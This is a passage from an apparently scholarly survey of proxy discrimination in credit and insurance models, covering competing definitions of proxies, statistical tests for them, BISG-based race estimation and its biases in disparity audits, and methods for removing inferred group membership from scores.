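Even when an input has the capacity to reveal a protected attribute and the model uses that input, this is still a weak basis for calling it a proxy. Suppose a model predicts sickle cell anaemia from a test for the gene that causes it. The gene is more common in some racial groups, so the test result has some capacity to reveal race, and the model uses it. But the result bears directly on the disease, and Tschantz finds it odd to say that it stands in for race.

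Capacity also varies with the population and with the other inputs. An input might be strongly associated with race in Atlanta but not at all in the rest of Georgia. The language people speak at home predicts whether they are immigrants much better when the country they live in is also known. A lender therefore can't safely copy another lender's list of proxies.

### Three accounts and two cases

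Scholars disagree mostly about which connection between the input, the protected attribute and the outcome makes the input a proxy. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts the answers into statistical, historical and intentional accounts and tests them on two invented cases.

In *Facebook Group*, the law forbids life insurers to use genetic information. An insurer's model does not receive genetic test results, but its inputs include whether a person belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In *Unintentional Redlining*, a bank trains a model without data on race. The model uses zip codes to predict repayment, and black and Latino applicants disproportionately lose access to loans.

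The main statistical account comes from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz. As Hellman reads them, an input is a proxy when it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. If the insurer knew who had the gene, membership of the Facebook group would not help it predict future claims any better, so membership is a proxy. Zip code is not a proxy for race on this account, because it also correlates with wealth and income and would still help the bank predict repayment if the bank knew everybody's race.

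This objection depends on the word "only". Tschantz quotes a passage in which Prince and Schwarcz require that an input's usefulness derive "at least in part" from its link with the group. Under that wording, zip code could count as a proxy to the extent that it predicts less once the bank accounts for race. This looser definition handles redlining better, but it also counts many ordinary inputs as proxies, since most of them get at least a little of their predictive power from group differences.

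On historical accounts, whether an input is a proxy depends on how it came to be linked to the protected attribute. Hellman once proposed, and then criticized, the view that an input is a proxy if it correlates with the protected attribute because of past discrimination or injustice. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, whose account Hellman discusses, holds a similar view but does not require a present correlation. For Johnson, an input is a proxy if a chain of causes beginning with discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. Zip code easily qualifies because of the history of segregated housing. Membership in the Facebook group does not, because people with a genetic disease and their families would probably seek each other's company even in a society that had never treated them badly.

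On the intentional account, an input is a proxy only if somebody chose it to select people by group. Hellman finds this view in American constitutional law, which is covered in the section on law. On this account, neither the insurer nor the bank used a proxy, because nobody at either one meant to select by genes or race. Hardly any machine learning model would use a proxy in this sense either.

The three accounts also give different verdicts on the lender's use of district.

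| Account | Facebook group | Zip code in redlining | District, Case 1 | District, Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical (strict) | Proxy | Not a proxy | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| Historical | Not a proxy | Proxy | Proxy if past exclusion explains where the groups live | Proxy if past exclusion explains where the groups live |
| Intentional | Not a proxy | Not a proxy | Not a proxy, unless the lender chose it to select by group | Not a proxy, unless the lender chose it to select by group |

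An auditor could fill in the first row from the lender's complete records, but would need a historian's help for the second and the lender's emails for the third.

### Why the accounts disagree

Hellman no longer thinks that examples can settle which account is right. All three describe ways people use the word. Hellman suspects that readers who feel the Facebook group "is" a proxy are answering a different question, which is whether the law should treat this input as if it were the protected attribute. Hellman thinks this is the question worth asking, and that calling an input a proxy in this sense means that using it requires the same strong justification as using A, though the use may still be permissible.

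What makes something a proxy in this sense depends on what the proxy is for. If Sarah signs a form that lets Paul vote for her at a club meeting, Paul is her proxy even if his opinions don't correlate with hers. Her signature is enough because a vote is an exercise of her autonomy. Hellman argues that for discrimination, what makes something a proxy depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes and not others.

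People disagree about what counts as discrimination. Suppose an employer, Jack, sincerely rejects race as a reason for hiring but unconsciously rates an applicant as less qualified because the applicant is black. Jack has not discriminated by race if discrimination means acting on a reason one accepts, but he has if it means that race caused the worse treatment. Unless some of what a model does is enough like acting for a reason, the first view allows only the intentional account, so a model could use a proxy only if a person had told it to. The second view is compatible with all three accounts, and the choice among them then depends on why the attribute is protected.

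Hellman takes the causal view of discrimination, and holds that race and sex are protected because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. On this account, an input is a proxy if using it sends a similar message. Turning away graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, sends much the same message as turning away women, so attendance at Wellesley is a proxy for sex. A university preference for applicants whose parents did not go to college does not demean anyone the way racial selection can, so it isn't a proxy for race, even if the university adopted it to admit more black and Latino students. Zip code is a closer case, but Hellman considers it a plausible proxy because people know the history of redlining, and this knowledge affects what a refusal based on address expresses.

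This view works well for inputs that people recognize, but much less well for machine learning, where an input may be a weighted mixture of forty browsing variables with no public meaning. Someone who thinks the law protects race to stop disadvantage from accumulating would reach a different result, because an obscure mixture can burden a group as heavily as a familiar input. The chapter *Learning to Discriminate* (2022) makes a related point about criminal sentencing, arguing that a tool that learns a perfect proxy for race is a problem on some explanations of why discrimination is wrong.

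Hellman's conclusion seems right, though it doesn't provide a formula. It implies that a team should write down why it is looking for proxies before measuring them. The statistical account fits if the team fears that the model is reconstructing race. But if the team wants to avoid passing on the effects of segregation, using that account will lead it to accept inputs it ought to worry about.

### Measuring what one input reveals

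Teams usually begin by measuring capacity, whichever account they adopt, because this requires only the inputs and A. Their methods are fairly improvised. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, cites research by Black and colleagues in which fair-lending practitioners described sorting variables into green, yellow and red lists, partly by judgement and partly by correlation, with no concrete threshold from regulators.

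Correlation is the simplest measure. A common alternative is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, which is zero when the two are independent. Weerts and colleagues calculated it for the Adult dataset, which holds records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The variable most strongly linked to sex was "relationship", a person's relationship to the householder, at 0.271. The variable most strongly linked to race was country of birth, at 0.094. In the lender example, district and group have a mutual information of 0.19 on the same scale and a correlation of 0.6.

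It is hard to say whether 0.271 is high. A table of counts is more informative, showing that 19,715 men and one woman have the value "husband", and 2,328 women and three men have the value "wife". These two values predict sex almost perfectly, while others, such as "not in family", give very little information about it and lower the average. Counts can also mislead. All 23 people born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 people are too few to support a rule, and country of birth does not determine ethnicity.

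Sharma's simulations show that an average can hide a revealing value. The group made up 20% of 10,000 simulated people. One input had a rare value, held by 1% of people, and 92% of those who held it belonged to the group. Another input rose slightly with group membership, and even in its most revealing tenth, only 31% of people belonged to the group. Both inputs had the same mutual information with group membership, 0.014. A flexible model can single out people with the rare value and treat them differently, so Sharma argues that a test should be based on an input's most revealing region instead of its average.

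For an input with categories, the auditor calculates the share of group members at each value and takes the largest. For a numeric input, the auditor first divides the range into regions, for example ten with equal numbers of people, and calculates the share in each. The input counts as a proxy if the largest share reaches a threshold T. Smaller regions can reveal smaller concentrations of group members but produce more false alarms. With one person per region, the largest share is always 100%. Sharma therefore recommends a confidence interval and a correction for testing many regions.

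An obvious threshold would be 95%, but this treats large and small groups very differently. The strength of the evidence is the Bayes factor B, which says how many times more common a region R is among members of the group than among everyone else:

B = P(X in R | member) / P(X in R | non-member).

If the group's share of the population is π, Bayes' rule gives

odds of membership in R = B · π / (1 − π).

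A fixed cut-off of 95% would almost never detect a proxy for a small minority. A share of 95% means odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19, so a region needs a Bayes factor of 19 divided by π/(1 − π) to reach the threshold. That is 4.75 for a group that is 80% of the population, 19 for a group that is half of it, and about 614 for a group that is 3% of it.

Sharma instead fixes B and lets the threshold vary. Turning the odds back into a share gives

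T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, 37% for one that makes up 3%, and nearly 99% for one that makes up 80%.

In the lender example, 80% of group b and 20% of group a live in South, so living in South has a Bayes factor of 4 for membership of group b. Since the groups are equal in size, 80% of people in South belong to group b. District passes the test if the lender sets B at 19 (T = 95%) and fails if it sets B at 3 (T = 75%). If group b were only 3% of applicants but the share of each group living in South stayed the same, group b would make up just 11% of South. The Bayes factor would still be 4, so the test results would be the same.

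They are also the same in Case 1 and Case 2, because the test ignores repayment. Sharma intends this, so that an input's status does not change with the prediction task. The drawback is that the test measures only capacity, so a strict enough setting would flag the sickle cell gene.

The result then depends on B, which the firm chooses. Sharma suggests taking reference points from inputs that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, even though credit scores differ between groups. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods. The algebra is sound, but a lender has an interest in a high B, so a regulator should ask for each input's Bayes factor, not just a list of the inputs that passed.

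### Adjusting an input instead of removing it

Lenders usually drop an input once they decide that it is a proxy, and lose whatever else it told them. Sharma proposes to alter it instead. A lender worried that length of credit history reveals age could, for instance, cap the longest histories. Sharma's input adjuster automates this idea. It learns a correction g from the model's other inputs, written X′, and adds it to the suspect input P:

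adjusted P = P + g(X′).

Training the adjuster lowers the largest share of group members in any region, with a penalty for large corrections. The adjuster needs the protected attribute A during training but not afterward.

Sharma tried this on Californian census data from 2018, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. People who gave their race as "some other race alone" made up 11.7% of the data and at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma, just above the 28% threshold for B = 3. One version of the adjuster reduced education's Bayes factor from 3.2 to about 1.5 and kept 77% of the AUC gain from education. Adding enough random noise to reduce the Bayes factor to only 2.6 removed about nine-tenths of the gain.

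These results look better than they are. The model receives both X′ and the adjusted input, and g is a fixed function of X′, so a sufficiently flexible model can subtract g(X′) and recover the original input. The adjustment makes one column less revealing without removing any information from the inputs as a whole, which may partly explain why the predictions hold up so well. Sharma acknowledges that the method deals only with what single inputs reveal.

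### Combinations of inputs

Any test that examines inputs one at a time can miss a proxy formed by a combination of inputs. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began to admit girls in a certain year. Once many women have graduated, attendance at the school alone predicts little about sex, and age alone predicts almost nothing. But everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man. A model that uses both inputs can identify these men, although each input would pass the test on its own.

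Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, build this dependence on context into their definition. An input is a proxy if, in some context, learning its value lets one infer A. Their example uses a German credit dataset that contains no single women applying for a car loan. A model rates one male applicant, Yahya, as a good risk, and one set of facts sufficient for that rating includes being single and wanting a car. Switching his recorded sex would not change the decision, so the simple attribute-change check detects no problem. Yet in this dataset, that set of facts can apply only to men. Single women do buy cars, so the pattern is specific to this sample, and an auditor should check it on other data before concluding that the model discriminates.

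Testing every combination of inputs separately soon becomes impractical. Fifty inputs form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 980 of the triples even if none of them predicted the protected attribute.

A better approach is to train a second model to predict the protected attribute A from all the inputs together, and to measure its accuracy. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the one that makes the decisions, so that the check can find any pattern the decision model could find. A linear model may miss a combination of inputs that a decision tree would use.

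With rich data, this check will nearly always find that the inputs predict the protected attribute, for the same reasons that redundant encoding is so common. A lender that banned every set of inputs from which someone could predict race could use few models. The auditor therefore needs to know how the decision model uses the information.

### Finding proxy use inside a model

To test a single input, an auditor can adapt the attribute-change check by switching that input instead of A. This check can't test a combination of inputs that the auditor hasn't identified. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes how to search the model's own calculations for such combinations.

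They explain the idea with a bank that serves two mostly white zip codes and two mostly black ones. If the bank lends only in the white zip codes, it is using zip code as a proxy for race. If it lends in one white and one black zip code, for reasons unrelated to race, zip code still influences the decision and could reveal race, but the bank is not using it as a proxy. A more devious bank favours the white zip codes but also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably decline, so its offers show no association with race. An auditor who looks only at inputs and decisions could hardly tell this bank from the second bank, but its model contains a step that sorts applicants by race.

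Datta and colleagues therefore say that a model uses a proxy when one of its intermediate calculations is closely associated with A and influences the output. The calculation's result must predict A and also be predictable from A. The innocent bank's calculation doesn't count as a proxy, because knowing applicants' race does not help to predict whether they live in one of its two chosen zip codes.

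In practice neither condition holds perfectly, so the method uses two thresholds. It measures association by mutual information, rescaled so that 1 means a perfect proxy. It measures influence as the chance that the decision changes when the component's value is replaced with that of another randomly chosen person. In the lender example, the component "lives in North" has an association of 0.16 with the group and an influence of 0.5. The algorithm lists every component that exceeds both thresholds. A person then judges which are acceptable, and a repair step replaces parts of the model with constants until the unacceptable ones fall below at least one threshold.

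On the Adult data, the researchers removed sex and trained a decision tree to predict high income, as a bank might when deciding on loans. The tree's first question was about "relationship", an input whose values include "husband" and "wife". In a smaller dataset of 125 Japanese credit applications, the model's decisions had very little association with sex (0.005), but its first question, about joblessness, had four times as much. A bank could reasonably defend asking about joblessness, which is why the method leaves the final decision to a person.

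The method needs full access to the model, which outside auditors seldom have. It can miss a proxy spread across many small components that each have little influence. It also depends on how the programmer wrote the model, because it analyzes the program itself. Datta and colleagues take this approach because they prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements for proxy use. A programmer could therefore hide a proxy by rewriting the same calculation in a form that the method doesn't detect.

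The lender's rule is the same in Case 1 and Case 2, so this search cannot distinguish them either. To find out whether the lender uses district because it reveals the group, an auditor needs repayment records and must fit the model twice, with and without A. In Case 1, the scores for North and South differ by 0.12 without A, and the difference vanishes when A is included. In Case 2, the difference is 0.20 both times. This test applies the statistical account, and on real data the input will often lose only some of its weight when A is included.

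Tschantz warns that the comparison can fail when inputs overlap heavily. Suppose two inputs predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, a common method that spreads weight over related inputs, gives each a weight of 0.5 when both are included and a weight of 1 when only one is. Each input then looks like a proxy for the other, and only knowledge of what the inputs mean can settle which one is the proxy. The comparison also requires the value of A for every applicant in the data, which lenders usually have to estimate.

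## Estimating group membership from addresses, names and other inputs

US law generally bars lenders from asking for an applicant's race except on mortgage applications, so lenders, regulators and researchers estimate it, most often from surnames and addresses. The estimates indicate how much a model that isn't given race could still infer about it from its inputs. Auditors also use them to compare how the model treats different groups. Even when the estimates are right for most people, the difference in treatment calculated from them can be badly wrong.

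### Why addresses reveal race

Addresses help predict a person's race in the United States because people of different races tend to live in different places, partly as a result of past policy. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded urban neighbourhoods by lending risk and coloured the lowest grade red on its maps, hence the term "redlining". It gave that grade to nearly all black neighbourhoods. The Federal Housing Administration largely refused to insure mortgages in such neighbourhoods, and many white homeowners signed covenants that barred sales to black families. Congress outlawed housing discrimination in 1968, but families who could not buy a house in one generation had less money to buy one in the next.

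Living in some places is still strong evidence of a person's race. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for one census block group (an area of at most a few thousand people) in Nebraska, based on survey data for 2014 to 2018. Native Americans were 17 times as likely as white Americans to live there, and black Americans were about one-fortieth as likely as white Americans. These ratios are Bayes factors of the kind that Sharma uses to test for proxies. In the lender example, district has a Bayes factor of only 4.

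### BISG step by step

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, combines two sets of public figures. The Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of people with each common surname, which gives P(A = a | s) for a surname s. Census counts also give P(g | A = a), the share of all members of a group who live in area g. BISG multiplies the two for each group, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

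P(A = a | s, g) = P(A = a | s) · P(g | A = a) / Σ [P(A = a′ | s) · P(g | A = a′)], where the sum is over all groups a′.

Here is the calculation for somebody called Smith in the Nebraska block group, using the inputs that Cheng and colleagues list.

| Group | Share of Smiths | Members living in the area, per million | Product | BISG estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.709 | 5.1 | 3.62 | 79.2% |
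| Native American | 0.009 | 89 | 0.80 | 17.5% |
| Black | 0.231 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.7% |
| Hispanic | 0.024 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.005 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0% |
| Other | 0.022 | 5.0 | 0.11 | 2.4% |

The surname Smith alone gives a 23% chance that this person is black and a 1% chance that they are Native American. Adding the address makes Native American the more likely of the two. A variant called BIFSG also multiplies by the share of each group that has the person's first name. If the first name is Michael, the estimate for white rises to 87% and the estimate for Native American falls to 11%.

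The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are independent within each group. This often fails because people live near relatives who share their surname. Suppose 30 members of group b and 10 members of group a in the lender example have the same surname. If they are spread across areas in the same proportions as the rest of their groups, 24 of the 30 and 2 of the 10 live in South, so someone with that surname in South has a 92% chance of belonging to group b. But if the 10 from group a are one extended family and all live in South, the true chance is 24 out of 34, or 71%, though BISG would still give 92%.

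Broad racial categories cause similar trouble. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The census also often undercounts minorities, and its surname tables leave out names with fewer than 100 bearers, which removes more minority names than white ones. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) note in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* that the resulting errors are strongly correlated with race.

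McCartan and colleagues tested BISG on North Carolina's voter file, in which nearly all voters report their own race. BISG's most likely group was correct for 76.2% of voters when their location was given only by county, and for 79.6% when it was given by census block. Guessing "white" for everyone would have been correct for 71%. BISG's probabilities are more useful than its best guess because they are fairly well calibrated.

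### What other inputs reveal

Studies of how well inputs reveal group membership usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the same measure as the AUC in the medical and credit studies. Here it is the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The curve plots the share of members above the cut-off for "member" against the share of non-members above it, as the cut-off falls. In the lender example, district has an AUROC of 0.80.

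When a group is small, a model can have a high AUROC even though most of the people it flags are not members. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population, and a model flags 90% of its members and 10% of everyone else. The AUROC is 0.90, but among 1,000 people the model flags 9 members and 99 non-members.

Cheng and colleagues started with the health records of more than 7.7 million American patients and analysed the 5.2 million that included a surname and self-reported race. They first trained a random forest to predict recorded race from the same name and address probabilities that BIFSG uses. The AUROC, averaged over the racial groups with equal weight, rose from 0.861 with BIFSG to 0.912 with the random forest. It rose most for Native American patients, from 0.690 to 0.832. The improvement seems to have come mostly from non-linear patterns that the BIFSG formula cannot represent.

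The researchers then added age, sex, marital status, insurance, allergies, vital signs and more than 1,000 diagnoses and procedures. In this comparison, which treated Asian patients and Pacific Islanders as separate groups, the average AUROC rose only from 0.893 to 0.907. The small gain is surprising because the researchers had chosen the diagnosis codes partly for their known links with race. Hundreds of weak clues add up to near-certainty in the textbook calculation because it assumes that they are independent. The clues in medical records overlap a great deal, as a patient's diabetes, blood pressure and weight do.

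This is good evidence against the idea that any large dataset encodes race almost perfectly. It does not show that medical inputs contain no information about race, because it measures only what they add to names and addresses. Most decision models do not receive full names and addresses. Models without them never did as well, though they still recovered some information about race.

How well a model can infer group membership also depends more on the type of data than on the number of columns. Cheng and colleagues cite research by Gichoya and colleagues in which computer vision models predicted patients' self-reported race from X-ray images with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99. They also cite a study in which models distinguished black from white patients using clinical notes, with an AUROC of up to 0.83, while more than 40 doctors could not tell from the same notes. However, models trained on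 heart ultrasound images could identify age and sex but could not reliably identify race. A hospital therefore has to test its own inputs rather than rely on its doctors to notice what a model can detect.

Gillis (2022) used mortgage application records from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston to simulate a lender. The other variables in the records predicted whether a borrower was older than the local median with an AUROC of 0.84, and predicted marital status with an AUROC of 0.90. Gillis regards these figures as a lower bound because newer lenders have much richer data. Gillis concludes that an algorithm can recover a protected characteristic from such records better than from classic proxies like zip codes, and Cheng and colleagues cite the study for this result about race. If so, a lender that deletes only zip codes does very little to prevent its algorithm from inferring protected characteristics.

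Whether a model would use this information depends on why the attribute predicts default. Gillis argues that if race predicts default only because it stands in for wealth, better data on wealth will make race less useful for prediction. Age, however, may affect a borrower's future income directly, so better data on age-related habits only make age easier to infer. It is therefore risky to generalize from race to other protected attributes.

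Cheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between preventing discrimination and detecting it. When inputs reveal race easily, a model that isn't given race can still discriminate by it, but an auditor can also detect disparities. Inputs that reveal race poorly make such discrimination less of a concern, but they leave the auditor able to detect very little. A lender can reduce this trade-off by giving names to the auditor but not to the model.

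### Measuring a gap with estimated groups

An auditor with BISG estimates can calculate each group's approval rate in two common ways. *Thresholding* assigns everybody to their most likely group and treats those labels as true. *Weighting* divides each person among the groups by probability, so somebody with a 30% chance of being black counts as 0.3 of a black applicant and 0.7 of an applicant from other groups.

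Suppose an auditor of the lender with two districts does not know anyone's group, but knows that 80% of people in North belong to group a and 80% in South belong to group b. Suppose the auditor also somehow learns which of the 1,000 applicants would repay. The table gives the gaps between the groups in percentage points.

| Gap between groups a and b | True | Weighting | Thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
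| Approval rate, both cases | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Repayment rate, Case 1 | 20 | 7.2 | 12 |
| Repayment rate, Case 2 | 12 | 12 | 20 |

Thresholding treats everyone in North as group a and everyone in South as group b, so it measures the gap between districts instead of the gap between groups. The resulting estimate is wrong in every case, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

Weighting gives exactly the right approval rates, because the lender decides by district alone and the auditor's estimate uses district. Among people in the same district, group makes no difference to the decision. In Case 2 it makes no difference to repayment either, so the estimated repayment rates are also right. In Case 1, members of group a repay more often than their neighbours in group b. Weighting spreads the repayments in North over everyone there in proportion to the estimate, so it counts some of group a's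 repayments as group b's. The estimated repayment rates are 83.6% for group a and 76.4% for group b, while the true rates are 90% and 70%.

McCartan and colleagues reproduce a formula for this error, which Chen and colleagues proved in 2019. For two groups and a large sample,

estimated rate − true rate = −E[Cov(Y, 1{A = a} | s, g)] / P(A = a),

where 1{A = a} equals 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else. The covariance measures whether members of the group have better outcomes than other people with the same surname and address. In Case 1 it is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.032 in each district, and dividing by group a's share of 0.5 gives 0.064, which is the 6.4 points missing from group a's repayment rate.

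The formula also gives the direction of the error. If a group does worse than others overall, and also does worse than other people with the same surname in the same place, weighting understates the gap. This is probably the usual situation, since race affects people's lives in many ways that names and addresses do not capture. If the group does better than other people with the same surname in the same place, for instance because a lender has a programme that favours minority applicants in every district, weighting overstates the gap. Collecting more data does not correct either error.

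The errors can be large. In North Carolina, the share of black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of white voters, but weighting put the gap at 24.1 points and thresholding at 32.5. Black and white voters called Smith in the same neighbourhood still tend to register with different parties, and both methods miss most of that difference. In small-business lending, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that BISG's errors made racial disparities in loan approvals look 43% smaller. The bias was greater for traditional lenders than for fintech lenders, so a regulator that relied on BISG could misjudge which type of lender has the larger gap.

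### When estimated race exaggerates a gap

A study of car insurance found errors in both directions. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, linked 1,851,858 North Carolina voters to average insurance prices for their ZIP code, age and sex. They used BIFSG to label each voter with the most likely racial group and compared regressions on these labels with regressions on the race voters had reported.

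About 81% of BIFSG's labels were correct, but it labelled only 65% of the 433,825 black voters as black and labelled 32% (140,072) as white. An auditor who wants to know how many black customers the method misses needs the 65% figure. The paper's figure of 73.9% for black voters is the share of people labelled black who were black.

To isolate the effect of mislabelling, the researchers first replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's reported race. With reported race, black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. With estimated race, the gap shrank to $1.71 because each estimated group included both black and white voters. People labelled black, who included 82,036 white voters, averaged $2.08 more than voters who reported being white. People labelled white, who included the 140,072 black voters, averaged $0.37 more.

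When the researchers went back to the actual premiums in their data, the gap came out too large instead.

| Black–white gap in monthly premium | Reported race | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Adjusted for age and sex | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Also adjusted for local income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

BIFSG mislabels voters systematically because its labels follow the dominant group in an area. It tends to label black voters in mostly white ZIP codes as white, and white voters in mostly black ZIP codes as black. If premiums are higher in the mostly black ZIP codes, the premium gap between the labelled groups is larger than the gap between the actual groups. Thresholding widened the lender's approval gap in the same way, from 60 points to 100. Xin and colleagues found that errors were larger in ZIP codes with unusual racial compositions, and that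 they were still correlated with unexplained differences in premiums after adjusting for local economic conditions. Before adjustment, the premium gaps for Hispanic and Asian voters were underestimated.

These numbers are better evidence about auditing methods than about what black drivers pay. Every premium is an average for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so race can affect it only through ZIP code, age and sex, whereas real premiums depend on many other factors. This design also favours weighting, which the study did not test. McCartan and colleagues' result implies that weighting would have recovered the unadjusted gap if the estimates of race had been accurate and had taken ZIP code, age and sex into account.

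### Correcting the gap with surnames

McCartan and colleagues' own method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), starts from the same BISG probabilities. Weighting assumes that race does not affect the outcome once surname and address are known, whereas BIRDiE assumes that *surname* does not affect the outcome once race and address are known. Among white voters in the same area, for example, a Smith should be no more likely to be a Democrat than a Thomas.

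The lender example shows why this helps. Suppose one surname is three times as common in group b as in group a, and another is three times as common in group a. In North, BISG gives people with the first name a 43% chance of belonging to group b and people with the second an 8% chance. In Case 1, they would repay at rates of 81.4% and 88.5%. If the surname itself makes no difference to repayment, the gap must come from the different shares of group b. Repayment falls by 0.2 points for each extra point of probability, so a line through the two rates reaches 90% where the chance of belonging to group b is zero and 70% where it is one, which are the true rates for groups a and b. In Case 2, people with either name in North would repay at 90%, the line would be flat, and the auditor would correctly conclude that group makes no difference within the district.

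An auditor who estimates group from district alone cannot use the calibration test that tells the two cases apart, because everyone in North has the same estimate. Adding names makes the test usable again.

BIRDiE fits a model to many surnames and areas at once, so its estimates for areas with few people also use data from the rest. On the North Carolina party data, it estimated the gap between black and white voters at 48.5 points, with an error 80% smaller than weighting's. More detailed addresses brought only minor improvements. These results weaken the trade-off between hiding race and measuring disparity, since an auditor can estimate a group's average fairly well without being able to identify its members.

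The assumption about surnames fails if the decision maker sees names and discriminates by them, which is what some audits are meant to detect. It also fails if surnames reveal differences within a racial category, such as country of origin. McCartan and colleagues checked for such differences by sorting surnames into nine groups by origin, using the 1930 census and a list of Asian surnames. Most of the remaining correlations with party were about 0.01, and including the groups changed the estimated registration rates by 1 point on average and 3.6 points at most. This is reassuring for party registration in North Carolina, but a lender would have to repeat the check on its own data.

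They also applied BIRDiE to 17 million American tax returns. They estimated that 10.6% of white filers claimed the deduction for mortgage interest in 2019, compared with 6.5% of black filers, 4.6% of Hispanic filers and about 12% of Asian filers. Tax returns do not record race, so nobody can check these figures against it, but they are probably more accurate than estimates from weighting would have been.

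### What an auditor can conclude without recorded data

Estimated groups work best for comparing the decisions of an algorithm whose inputs the auditor knows. If the estimate of race uses everything the algorithm used, race cannot make any further difference to the decision, and weighting by the estimate gives the right gap between groups. This is easy when the only input is a district but much harder for a model with forty inputs, because census tables don't show how browsing history or length of employment is distributed by race. An auditor who leaves those inputs out may get a gap that is too large or too small.

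Equal opportunity and calibration are harder to audit this way, because groups may differ in their outcomes for reasons not recorded in any input. An auditor who assumes nothing about those reasons can calculate only a range. Xin and colleagues cite work by Kallus and colleagues that derives such ranges. In Case 1, the district totals are consistent with any repayment gap from 40 points in favour of group a to 28 points in favour of group b, which is too wide a range to settle many arguments.

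If weighting shows a gap, and there is good reason to think the group also does worse within each neighbourhood, the true gap is probably larger. A finding of no gap is much weaker evidence, since weighting can understate a real difference by more than half. A label from thresholding should never be treated as a fact about an individual customer, given how many black voters BIFSG labelled as white.

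Estimates for small groups need particular caution. With only names and addresses, Cheng and colleagues' model identified 7% of Pacific Islander patients. BISG normally combines Pacific Islanders with Asian Americans, which can hide serious differences. In the same patient records, asthma was nearly twice as common among Pacific Islanders as among Asian patients.

Even a small amount of recorded data helps with most of these problems. McCartan and colleagues recommend checking estimates against a random sample of people whose race is on record. In a large population with the repayment rates of Case 1, a sample of 400 people would measure the 20-point gap to within about 8 points, which is more accurate than weighting could be with data on millions of people. The sample has to be random because people who volunteer their race may differ from those who don't.

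Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use such data to improve the estimates themselves. They combine census figures with recorded race from the setting under audit, and calculate each area's racial make-up separately for each outcome, such as getting or not getting a loan. Like BIRDiE, their method assumes that surnames are unrelated to outcomes within a racial group.

Companies that are not allowed to hold data on race, or whose customers do not trust them with it, could instead use a trusted intermediary. Xin and colleagues point to proposals in the United Kingdom for intermediaries that would hold demographic records and run the comparison without passing anyone's race to the insurer or lender.

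## Removing inferred group membership from a prediction

A lender with records of its applicants' groups can use them to correct its scores as well as to audit them. What needs correcting is visible in the earlier formula for a blind score, which for any number of groups is

r(x) = Σ r(x, a) · P(A = a | X = x), where the sum is over all groups a.

The first factor is the repayment rate among members of group a with inputs x. The second is the best estimate of the applicant's group that those inputs allow. Nobody has to program this estimate into the model, because some values of x are more common in group a than in other groups, and a model that fits past repayments well will reproduce the effect of this difference on repayment.

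In Case 1 of the lender example, r(x, a) is 0.20 higher than r(x, b) in both districts, so the blind score rises with an applicant's chance of belonging to group a, from 0.74 in South to 0.86 in North. In Case 2, r(x, a) and r(x, b) are equal, so that chance doesn't affect the score. A blind model therefore uses inferred group membership if and only if its inputs carry information about the group and the group still predicts the outcome among people with the same inputs.

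### Averaging over fixed weights

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, propose to keep the first factor and replace the second. The designer fits a model with A, then calculates

h(x) = Σ r(x, a) · P*(a),

where P* is a set of group weights that is the same for every applicant. The usual choice is each group's share of the population. The finished score depends only on x, so it satisfies treatment parity, and it no longer changes with how strongly x suggests one group or another. Sharma's input adjuster alters an input before training, which a flexible model may be able to undo. Averaging happens after training, so the model can't undo it.

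| | Blind score | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, North / South | 0.86 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Case 1, average gap between groups | 0.072 | 0 |
| Case 2, North / South | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.70 |
| Case 2, average gap between groups | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With equal weights, both districts in Case 1 score 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80. In Case 2, the two groups repay at the same rate within each district, so averaging over them leaves the scores unchanged. The blind model uses district only to infer group membership in Case 1 and does not infer it at all in Case 2, yet the gap between the groups' average scores is larger in Case 2. An auditor who looked for inference by comparing average scores would therefore suspect the lender in Case 2 instead of the one in Case 1.

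A better measure is the difference between the blind and averaged scores, which for two groups is

r(x) − h(x) = [P(A = a | X = x) − P*(a)] · [r(x, a) − r(x, b)].

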